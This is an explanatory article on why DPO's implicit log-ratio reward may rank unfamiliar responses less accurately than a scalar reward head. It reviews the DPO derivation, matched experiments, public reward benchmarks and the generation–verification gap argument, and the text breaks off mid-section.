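# Why DPO's log-ratio reward may generalize worse than a scalar reward head

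## What are the two rewards, and how do they differ?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, which should be higher for responses that people would like better. Once a language model has learned to write, chatbot developers can use these scores to pick the best of several drafts, or to run reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Training a model on people's judgements in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

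Most reward models are slightly modified language models, and there are two common ways to get a score from one. A developer can add a small output layer, called a scalar head, that computes the score from the network's internal state. The developer can also use the model without an added layer and take the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the model it was trained from. This log-ratio score comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced as a simpler substitute for RLHF.

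The log-ratio reward and the scalar reward head can use the same network, data and loss function. Even then, the log-ratio often ranks unfamiliar responses less accurately, as Lin, Seto and colleagues measured in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024). The reason is not obvious.

### Tokens, probabilities and preference pairs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in a response, the network takes the prompt and the response tokens so far and computes a hidden representation, a vector h of fixed length D. The output layer is a matrix U, called the unembedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is the inner product of its row with h. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one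 and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

The model is autoregressive, meaning that each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions. A product of many numbers below one is tiny, so researchers usually work with its logarithm, which is a sum over tokens.

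The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, with the label coming from a person or from another model. To turn such labels into a training signal, both kinds of reward model rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

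Equal rewards give a 50% probability that the chosen response is preferred. If its reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. The Bradley–Terry loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is 0.693 when the rewards are equal and falls towards zero as the chosen response's reward rises above the other's. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), adding the same constant to every reward therefore leaves it unchanged, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

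### A number from the hidden representation

The scalar-head reward is the simpler of the two to write down:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the hidden representation of the prompt and the complete response, by default the vector at the last token. u is a vector of D numbers that training adjusts, usually together with the rest of the network. The score does not use the unembedding matrix, so the words in the response affect it only through h(x, y).

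### A number from two probabilities

The log-ratio looks odd at first sight, since a change in probability is not an obvious measure of quality. It comes from the objective that RLHF was already using. For each prompt, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

(average reward of responses sampled from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is fixed and is normally the model from which training starts. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The constant β > 0 sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. This penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward is still accurate.

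Rafailov and colleagues start from the known exact solution to this problem. Writing the KL term out, the quantity to maximize is the average over π of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of

log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β

Now define a normalizing sum over all possible responses, and a new distribution built from it:

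Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The values of π_r are non-negative and sum to one, so π_r is a probability distribution. We can then write the quantity to minimize as KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π_r. So the best policy is π_r, the reference model reweighted towards high-reward responses.

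That result gives a policy from a reward. DPO runs it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is hopeless to compute, because it sums over every response the model could possibly write. But it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one from the other. One can therefore drop it, put the network under training in the place of π_r, and minimize the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with the reward

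r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

This is the log-ratio reward, and DPO minimizes that loss. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. At the start of training, π and π_ref are usually the same model, so every response has a reward of zero.

Because log-probabilities add, the log-ratio reward is also a sum with one term per token. Each term is β times the log of the token's new probability divided by its old one, and it involves the hidden representation of the text before the token and the row of U for that token. The log-ratio therefore depends directly on the specific words of a response, whereas the scalar head uses only its summary vector. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes how researchers now use the separate terms as token-by-token rewards in reinforcement learning, so the log-ratio is more than a by-product of DPO.

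One can call this reward "generatively parameterized" because it comes from the model's probabilities of generating the response. Here the term refers only to the log-ratio, not to a model that writes out a verdict. It also excludes a related design in which a developer asks the model whether a response is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Razin, Lin and colleagues treat that design separately in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025).

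### A pair in numbers

Take β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, and two responses short enough to have sizeable probabilities.

| Response | Reference probability | Trained probability | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.1 × ln(1.5) ≈ 0.041 |
| Rejected | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.1 × ln(0.8) ≈ −0.022 |

The chosen response has the higher reward, so the log-ratio ranks the pair correctly. The margin is about 0.063, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 51.6% chance that the chosen response is preferred, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.662. The log-ratio measures how far training has moved a response's probability, regardless of how high that probability is, so it can rank the pair correctly even though the trained model still generates the rejected response more than twice as often as the chosen one.

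Chen, Malladi and colleagues proved in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) that DPO corrects the order of the likelihoods in a misordered pair only once the loss on that pair falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on how strongly the reference model favoured the rejected response. In the example, where it favoured that response five to one, the threshold is about 0.616. In practice, training seldom gets that far. When they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misordered training pairs by the point of lowest validation loss.

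Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the chosen response. Under Chen and colleagues' formula for the ideal solution, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one should grow by a factor of (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, which would raise odds of 1:5 to more than 11:1. So a DPO model as people actually train it can be far from the optimum that the derivation describes.

Chen and colleagues use "ranking accuracy" for the comparison of likelihoods and "reward accuracy" for the comparison of log-ratios. They consider likelihoods more important in practice because users receive samples from the model. That is fair for a chatbot, but for a scorer the reward is what matters, so from here on "ranking accuracy" means the comparison of rewards.

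### What each form can express

Rafailov and colleagues proved that the log-ratio form can, in principle, fit any pattern of preference. If the reference model gives every response a probability above zero and β is positive, then for any reward function r there is a distribution π whose log-ratio reward equals r up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The proof is the derivation above, where subtracting β log Z(x) from r leaves a log-ratio.

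They also proved that each family of rewards that differ only by such a prompt-only term contains exactly one log-ratio reward. Because probabilities sum to one, no policy can raise the log-ratio of every response to a prompt at once, whereas a scalar head can add 5 to the reward of every response. Adding a constant doesn't affect ranking, since it cancels within every pair. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) restates the result similarly, using β log Z(x) to pick out the one log-ratio reward in each family.

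If the policy can represent any distribution and the data are unlimited, the two rewards can encode the same preferences. Any gap between them has to come from finite data and from the solution that training reaches.

A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so it cannot represent every distribution, and can therefore express only some log-ratio rewards. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) showed in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then learns whichever of these rewards best fits the preferences, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs in the data. The result can be bad even with unlimited clean data.

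Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter θ, which gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising θ necessarily makes response 1 more probable and response 2 less probable. If nearly all the data compare response 1 with response 3, DPO correctly learns that response 1 is better and raises θ, but this also makes response 2, the best of the three, the least probable.

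Real networks may therefore still limit which rewards the log-ratio can express, and the theorem from Rafailov and colleagues does not rule this out. But the example has only one parameter, and the analysis behind it holds for large β, when the policy barely moves. A scalar head on a finite network can also produce only some reward functions, so the example does not show that the log-ratio is more limited on the same network. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compared DPO with RLHF and found that either can perform better, depending on whether the policy or the reward model cannot represent the truth. They judged the final policies and did not measure ranking. They also constructed a task in which both methods can represent the truth perfectly but DPO still needs far more data to recover a good reward. So finite data and training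 remain the most likely main causes of any gap in generalization, though the network's architecture may also contribute.

### Ranking accuracy and the two kinds of shift

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward, with ties counting as half. A reward that gives every response the same number therefore scores 50%. The measure ignores the size of the margin, so multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change it. This makes it a reasonable way to compare two rewards on different scales. For the same reason, β affects training but has no effect on ranking accuracy once the model is fixed.

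Held-out pairs can differ from the training pairs in wording or in domain. In a wording shift, the responses keep their meaning but use different tokens. Razin and colleagues produced such tests by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses in a chat dataset or translate them into French or Spanish. In a domain shift, the subject or task changes, as when a reward model trained on chat has to score code. The label depends on the training data, so a set of maths problems is a domain shift for a model trained on chat but only a wording shift for one trained on other maths problems.

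Lin and colleagues instead separate a prompt shift, where the prompts come from a new source, from a response shift, where the prompts are familiar but another model wrote the responses. A response shift can change wording, style and quality at once, so it is not the same as a wording shift.

A developer who only wants a chatbot may never compute the log-ratio, and a model that ranks responses well may not write well. Rafailov and colleagues tested what a DPO model writes under a domain shift by training it on summaries of Reddit posts and testing it on news articles. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for a model trained with conventional RLHF. The researchers left open how DPO generalizes compared with learning an explicit reward.

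Ranking accuracy matters when the reward is used to label new responses, as in iterative DPO. In each round, the current model generates responses, a reward model ranks them, and the resulting pairs become the next round's training data. Each ranking error therefore trains the model towards the worse response. Much of the text is also unfamiliar to the reward model, because the current model keeps changing and the prompts are often new. Lin and colleagues ran two such rounds on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, starting from a DPO model that won 10.09% of comparisons against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. The win rate rose to 13.86% with the scalar head as labeller and to 11.13% with the log-ratio. This is one small model on one benchmark, but the result is consistent with the log-ratio mislabelling more of the new pairs.

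## How large is the accuracy gap, and where has it been measured?

On unfamiliar data, the scalar head ranks about 3 percentage points more pairs correctly than the log-ratio, while on familiar data the two are about equal. Lin and colleagues estimated this in the first systematic matched comparison. They trained both rewards from the same starting network on the same preference pairs, so the rewards differed mainly in form.

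Public benchmarks show gaps of up to about 20 points, but they compare released models that also differ in training data, starting network and training recipe. In at least one comparison on shared training data, the log-ratio scored higher.

### The matched experiment

Lin and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) on three preference datasets each. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of human-labeled conversations. Arena contains conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, where people compare two models' answers. UltraFeedback covers a wide range of instructions, and GPT-4 chose the better responses.

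For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers trained a scalar head and a log-ratio reward, using three random seeds for each. They measured ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset ("inside" in the table) and on five other datasets ("outside"). The outside datasets were the other two training datasets, the chat dataset Nectar, the question-answering dataset WebGPT and a set of summaries with human ratings.

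| Model | Training data | Inside: log-ratio | Inside: scalar head | Outside: log-ratio | Outside: scalar head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
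| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

Averaged over the nine rows, accuracy inside the training distribution is 76.7% for the log-ratio and 76.6% for the scalar head. Both drop more than 10 points outside it, but the log-ratio drops about 3 points further, to 63.5% compared with 66.3% for the scalar head.

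The scalar head is more accurate on unfamiliar pairs in every row, though not always by much. For Gemma-7B trained on Arena, it leads by 1 point, which is less than the variation between seeds. For Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, the log-ratio was 3.6 points better on familiar pairs but 2 points worse on unfamiliar ones. If the log-ratio had simply learned less from the data, it should have been less accurate on both.

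In the published version of their paper, Lin and colleagues also report that the scalar head won 52.4% of comparisons within the training distribution and 95.2% outside it. They put the largest accuracy gap at 7 points, but the largest difference between out-of-distribution averages in the table is 4.9, so the 7 presumably comes from an individual test.

It's hard to say from these models whether the gap shrinks with size. It averages 3.7 points for Gemma-2B and 1.4 for Gemma-7B, but 3.2 for Mistral-7B, which is about the same size as Gemma-7B.

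Bad training settings could produce a gap like this, so Lin and colleagues tuned each method separately. They tried several learning rates and numbers of passes through the data, as well as several values of β for the log-ratio. The best scalar head used one pass, while the best log-ratio used two passes, a lower learning rate, and β = 0.03. The comparison therefore uses the same data for both methods but different amounts of training.

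The researchers tuned settings only for the two Gemma models on UltraFeedback and reused them everywhere else, which could affect individual rows. For Gemma-7B, accuracy on the UltraFeedback validation pairs ranged from 78.1% to 80.5% across the log-ratio settings they list, a spread nearly as wide as the gap they were measuring. Still, the scalar head also leads on out-of-distribution data by 3.6 and 1.3 points in the two rows where both methods had their own tuning. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the researchers chose the settings for accuracy on in-distribution data, and other settings might generalize better.

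Switching datasets changes both the prompts and the responses. To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues ran two more tests with Gemma-2B. To test a change in prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with labels from the same group of raters. To test a change in responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The scalar head was more accurate in both tests, so neither kind of change is solely responsible for the gap.

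### Where the log-ratio won

Although the scalar head did better on average, the log-ratio reward scored higher in four of the 15 out-of-distribution comparisons that Lin and colleagues report for Gemma-2B. After training on Arena, the log-ratio reward scored 67.0% on UltraFeedback, against 66.2% for the scalar head, and 68.8% on Nectar, against 67.8%. After training on HH-RLHF, it was 1.3 points ahead on summaries and within 0.1 points of the scalar head on WebGPT. The scalar head's largest leads were close to 5 points, for example on Nectar after training on HH-RLHF.

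Eleven wins out of 15 is well short of the published 95% win rate, so that rate probably counts averages over the five outside datasets rather than single tests. The breakdown also differs somewhat from the main results. Averaging its columns gives the scalar head a lead of 2.1 points for Gemma-2B, compared with 3.7 in the table above. The two may come from different sets of runs. Either way, the 3-point estimate is rough.

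The exceptions are larger on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, assembled pairs on chat, safety and reasoning in which people had verified that one response was better, for instance because the other contained a bug. Lin and colleagues ran their Gemma-2B models on it:

| Training data | Average: log-ratio | Average: scalar head | Reasoning: log-ratio | Reasoning: scalar head |
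|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 60.1 | 56.3 | 73.6 | 62.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 61.6 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 70.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 63.8 | 69.4 | 71.7 | 83.0 |

The choice of training data can reverse the result on a particular kind of test. On the reasoning pairs, which are mostly code and maths, the log-ratio leads by 11.6 points after training on Arena and trails by 11.2 after training on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues suggest that Arena-trained models benefit from the chat pairs in RewardBench, but that would not explain a lead on code and maths.

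### What a few points cost in training

A three-point accuracy gap can have a noticeable practical effect. In Lin and colleagues' iterative DPO experiment, the reward model scored eight responses to each prompt, and the highest and lowest became the new training pair. The model trained on scalar-head labels scored 2.7 points higher on AlpacaEval than the one trained on log-ratio labels.

Nearly all of that lead appeared in the first round, after which the length-corrected win rate was 13.56% with scalar-head labels and 11.02% with log-ratio labels. Over both rounds, the scalar-head labels raised the win rate 3.8 points above that of ordinary DPO, while the log-ratio labels raised it 1.0 point. Ordinary DPO had added 4.2 points to the original model's 5.88%.

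Ranking accuracy may not explain all of that difference. The log-ratio came from the same DPO model that wrote the first round of responses, whereas the scalar head was a separately trained model. A model that labels its own responses could reinforce its own mistakes, even if it ranked pairs written by others as accurately as the scalar head did. Using a second, independently trained DPO model as the labeller would help separate the two effects.

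### Other comparisons on shared data

Razin and colleagues also trained both rewards from the same models on the same data. The log-ratio was less accurate on familiar pairs and on reworded responses, but comparable or better when the subject changed. They trained on UltraFeedback, and on that dataset the scalar head was also more accurate on familiar pairs for Lin and colleagues' two Gemma models, by 2.7 and 2.6 points. Lin and colleagues found no average gap on familiar pairs across all their datasets, largely because the log-ratio did better on Arena and HH-RLHF.

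*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a result in the opposite direction. In most of the benchmark, GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, and the rejected one contains an error that can be as small as a single wrong word. Each response has a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. A reward model has to score the correct response higher in every combination of styles, including those where the wrong answer looks more polished.

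Liu and colleagues compared scalar heads and DPO models from the Tulu 2.5 series, a family of open models from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which compared DPO with reinforcement learning from a separate reward model. For each of four preference datasets, the series includes a scalar head and a DPO model trained on that dataset. The average accuracies were:

| Training data | Scalar head | Log-ratio | DPO model without its reference |
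|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The log-ratio was more accurate in all four comparisons, by 3.8 points on average, slightly more than the scalar head's lead in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Both studies used HH-RLHF and got opposite results on it, so the training data alone doesn't determine which reward is better.

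Liu and colleagues find that accuracy falls sharply when they leave out the reference model and score responses by their probability under the trained model alone. They suggest that the reference model therefore gives the log-ratio its advantage, but this doesn't follow. DPO trains the ratio, so removing half of it should lower accuracy whether or not the ratio is better than a scalar head.

This comparison deserves less weight than Lin and colleagues' experiment. Liu and colleagues used existing models instead of tuning both methods themselves, so the preference data match but the training settings may not. All four pairs also come from one model family, and none of the models is very accurate, given that random guessing would score 50%. Still, the DPO model won in all four pairs, which makes it unlikely that the scalar head is better on every kind of unfamiliar data.

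The accuracy gap may also depend on the type of test. When two responses differ by a few words, a score built from individual token probabilities might be more sensitive to the difference than a score read from a single summary vector, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Why public benchmarks show larger gaps

RewardBench, the first large benchmark of reward models, helped draw attention to the accuracy gap in 2024. DPO models did well on the main sections. Tulu-2-DPO-70B, for example, scored 97.5% on ordinary chat and 83.9% on safety. But Lambert and colleagues also included Prior Sets, a section of older test data such as Anthropic's helpfulness conversations and OpenAI's summary ratings. Among the 20 best open models, those trained with DPO scored 48% to 56% on Prior Sets, while the scalar heads and similar classifiers scored 71% to 75%.

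Lin and colleagues' data suggest that most of the 20-point gap does not come from the form of the reward. They tested Gemma-2B on HH-RLHF and on summaries, which overlap in source with Prior Sets. When both rewards were trained on UltraFeedback, the scalar head beat the log-ratio by only 1.2 points on HH-RLHF and 1.8 on summaries. The scalar head itself scored 58.0% and 62.5%, far below the 71% to 75% of the public scalar heads.

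Training data may explain the rest of the gap. Lambert and colleagues point out that some high-scoring classifiers, including UltraRM-13B, were trained on the training portions of the same older datasets. The Starling reward models were not and still scored well, so direct overlap explains only part of the difference.

The starting network also affects accuracy. Lambert and colleagues list five 7-billion-parameter models whose last training stage was DPO on UltraFeedback. All five use the log-ratio, but their overall RewardBench scores range from 66.4 to 73.4. They differ in their base models and in their training before DPO, and those differences change the score by more than twice the gap that Lin and colleagues found between the log-ratio and a scalar reward head.

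Log-ratio scores, unlike those from a scalar head, also depend on a reference model. An evaluator needs the exact one used in training, and developers don't always say which it was. When Lambert and colleagues substituted a similar but wrong reference model, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Leaving the reference out lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 18 points, depending on the model. A low score for a public DPO model can therefore be partly due to an error in the evaluation.

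Later benchmarks have the same difficulty. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) altered the prompts or responses in RM-Bench, for example by adding typing errors to a prompt or translating a response, and measured how much confidence 26 public reward models lost in the correct response. This differs from ranking accuracy because a model can become less confident without changing its ranking. On the chat pairs, Tulu-2-DPO-13B was one of only four models with no statistically significant loss under any of the ten alterations. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, the only other DPO model in the group, lost confidence under all five changes to the responses. Because the two DPO models had such different results, the audit doesn't show whether log-ratio rewards are more fragile in general.

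Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models adjust to what a particular user wants. Each item has four responses to the same request, written in different styles, and a set of prompts that each make one of them the best fit. A prompt might ask for a precise definition of armed robbery for a legal document, or for an explanation that would hold the attention of teenagers. The main results for 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama-3.1 family were:

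| Model | Form of reward | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Log-ratio | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Scalar head | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar head | 64.7 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar head | 68.0 | 46.6 |

Random guessing scores 50% on pairs and 25% on the best of four. The Tulu DPO model scores only a little higher, and it trails the newer Skywork model by 12.6 points on pairs. But the three scalar heads also differ by up to 5.3 points, so a good part of the 12.6-point gap has causes other than the log-ratio.

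Another scalar-head model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 50.0% on pairs, below both DPO models in the study. It scored 79.3 overall on RewardBench, so the low result may come from a fault in the evaluation rather than a real failure to generalize.

The two Tulu 3 models are the most closely matched pair, and Zhou and Li conclude from them that explicit reward heads are better evaluators. Their 7.3-point gap is more than twice the average gap in Lin and colleagues' experiment. This could be because adapting to individual users is especially hard for a log-ratio, or because the two models, despite sharing a starting network, may have been trained on different pairs or with different settings.

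## Must a log-ratio reward learn to write good answers in order to rank them?

Several researchers have suggested that the log-ratio ranks less accurately because it has a harder task to learn. Training can raise the log-ratio of a good response only by making the model more likely to write it, whereas a scalar head can output a higher number. If good responses are harder to write than to recognize, the log-ratio should need more data and make more mistakes on unfamiliar pairs.

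A task has a generation–verification gap when producing a correct answer is harder than checking one. Sudoku is an example, since anyone can check a completed grid in a minute. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found a gap in creative writing by having a language model write several drafts and pick the best one. The picks were better than a single draft, and the advantage grew with the number of drafts. It was also larger for Qwen3-8B than for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

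Checking an answer is easier than writing one only on some tasks. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found this gap on factual questions only when the model's exposure to the facts in training fell within a certain range, and it cites other work in which models generated better than they verified. If this explanation is right, the log-ratio's disadvantage should vary between tasks and disappear where checking is no easier than writing.

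### From a conjecture to an experiment

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) raised the idea in one sentence of *RLHF Workflow*, a guide to training chatbots in repeated rounds. To explain why a policy improves when a reward model labels its new responses, they conjectured that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy. As an example, they cited a ranking model with only 0.4 billion parameters whose labels had helped train a strong Mistral chat model. They did not test the conjecture, and it compares the reward model with how well the policy writes responses, not with how well the policy's log-ratio scores them. Lin and colleagues applied the idea to the log-ratio, writing that its quality depends on the model's generative power.

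*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method on a similar hypothesis, that a model can learn to evaluate responses more easily than to produce them when preference data are scarce. A policy writes pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and the policy trains on the labels with DPO. The researchers occasionally update the judge with a few true labels. Most of the tasks are artificial, so that the true score is known. In one, the policy has to fit as many of 30 common words as possible into a short text.

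The researchers compared three judges on four of these tasks, using small models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters: a scalar head, a separate DPO model that received the same true labels and only scored responses, and the policy's own log-ratio. The scalar head and the separate DPO model did about equally well. The policy judging itself failed to converge on two tasks, did poorly on a third, and did best on the fourth, where the true score was itself a difference between two models' log-probabilities.

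The tie counts against the idea that a log-ratio judges badly because it must learn to write good answers, since the separate DPO model used the same form of reward as the self-judging policy. Singhal and colleagues suspect that self-judging failed because the policy trained on its own noisy labels, which corrupted its later judgements. The same problem may partly explain why log-ratio labels gave worse results in Lin and colleagues' iterative experiment.

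A smaller experiment by Singhal and colleagues favours the scalar head. They started with a scalar head and a DPO model that were equally accurate on the original data, trained each on 50 new pairs that the policy had written in the first 6.25% of its training, and tested them on 250 other pairs from the same period. On three tasks, the scalar head's accuracy rose from 60% to 62%, from 43% to 57% and from 48% to 56%, while the log-ratio's stayed at about 56%, 44% and 54%. Singhal and colleagues call this initial evidence that scalar heads adapt faster. But the log-ratio's accuracy hardly changed, which could also mean that its training steps were too small to have any effect.

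### Why a judge might need less data

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of the argument. It begins with a puzzle. Conventional RLHF trains a reward model before training the policy, and this extra step should not help, because the reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the preference data do.

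Under ideal conditions, RLHF and direct training on the preferences provably give the same policy. The reward model and the policy must be able to express the same set of rewards, and each training stage must find the exact optimum. A version of the theorem covers DPO with its reference model, provided that the network can represent the optimal policy.

Their experiments gave a different result. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same starting network and preference data for both routes. For the two-stage route, they trained a scalar head, sampled 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the summaries that the scalar head ranked highest and lowest. The resulting policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher than that of ordinary DPO.

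Swamy and colleagues then tested other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts with scalar-head labels barely improved the policy. This suggests that the extra samples, which contain no new human judgements, don't help just by making optimization easier. Scalar-head labels still improved a DPO policy when all the original preference pairs came from a single model, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on scalar heads making better use of varied data.

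The explanation they favour has three steps:

1. For many tasks, the reward is a simpler function than the best policy. In a maze, for instance, one can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one reliably from any position, a policy needs the right direction at every point.
2. Neural networks can learn simpler functions from fewer examples, so preference data pin down a good reward sooner than a good policy.
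3. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. A large network can represent complicated rewards as well as simple ones, and classical learning theory predicts that the reward model and the policy need equally many examples when they can express equally many functions. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on other research suggesting that training favours simple functions. They did not measure how complex the rewards and policies were in their own experiments.

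The argument also has to deal with the derivation of DPO, in which every reward corresponds to an optimal policy and the other way round. One might expect a simple reward to remain simple when written as a log-ratio. Swamy and colleagues reply that the conversion is itself difficult, because a token's probability under the optimal policy depends on everything that could follow it. With β = 1 and no reference model, the score of a token after a given prefix is

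Q(prefix, token) = log Σ exp( r(x, y) )

where the sum runs over every complete response y that begins with that prefix and token. Apart from a constant at each position, these are the scores that the policy's output layer has to produce. A scalar head sees only the finished response and never has to consider how else it might have continued. On this account, fitting a log-ratio to the preferences is as hard as learning to write.

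### Evidence on summaries

Swamy and colleagues also measured ranking directly. They trained three rewards from the same network and data: a scalar head, the response's log-probability with no reference model, and DPO's log-ratio. On held-out pairs, the scalar head was the most accurate and the log-ratio the least. The order was the same when they used each reward to choose the best of many new summaries. The reference model therefore accounts for only part of the difference, since the log-probability reward doesn't use one and was still less accurate than the scalar head.

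This is evidence of a ranking gap even on familiar data, where Lin and colleagues found none on average. It doesn't identify the cause, because a scalar head and a sum of log-probabilities differ in several ways besides the difficulty of learning to write good answers.

To test the cause, Swamy and colleagues looked for tasks where writing should be no harder than judging. They first shortened the summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan. Further DPO training with scalar-head labels, which had improved DPO policies on ordinary summaries, now raised the win rate by at most about one point. They then replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a metric that roughly counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written one. A reward model can predict this score exactly only if it has access to the human-written summary, and a policy with the same access could copy it. With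 this metric, the extra training brought no improvement.

They also found that a scalar head picked summaries nearly as well on a network much smaller than the policy's as on one the same size. This fits the assumption that judging a summary is relatively simple.

The two-word and ROUGE-L results are good evidence about policies, because the theory predicted them and competing theories did not. They are indirect evidence about ranking, because both experiments measured the quality of the final summaries. The log-ratio for a two-word summary is also a sum over far fewer tokens, so any problem that builds up over a long response would shrink along with the generation–verification gap.

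The theory is harder to test by varying the amount of data. It predicts that the two-stage route loses its advantage with unlimited preference data, but the 10-to-12-point difference stayed about the same across all the dataset sizes that Swamy and colleagues tried. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the best policy. That may be true, but then a prediction about unlimited data is of little help in checking the theory.

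### Does the log-ratio need a larger network?

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper from a 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), also found that generating high-quality answers is generally harder than telling good answers from bad ones. It suggests this as an intuitive reason for DPO's weaker generalization. The paper also found that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective well, and it proposes removing the softmax from DPO's reward as a remedy.

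The capacity finding is more relevant to ranking than the other finding, because it concerns the log-ratio's own training objective. But a network that is too small should have trouble with familiar pairs as well as unfamiliar ones. Lin and colleagues' models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, ranked familiar pairs equally well on average with either reward, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the gap they found on unfamiliar pairs. Capacity could still matter for smaller models or more complicated preferences.

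### A perfect ranking from a poor writer

Razin and colleagues argue that the difficulty of writing good answers cannot explain the ranking gap, because a log-ratio can rank perfectly while the underlying model almost never writes a correct answer. They consider tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect. A reward is a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct response at least δ higher than every incorrect response to the same prompt, so it ranks all such pairs correctly.

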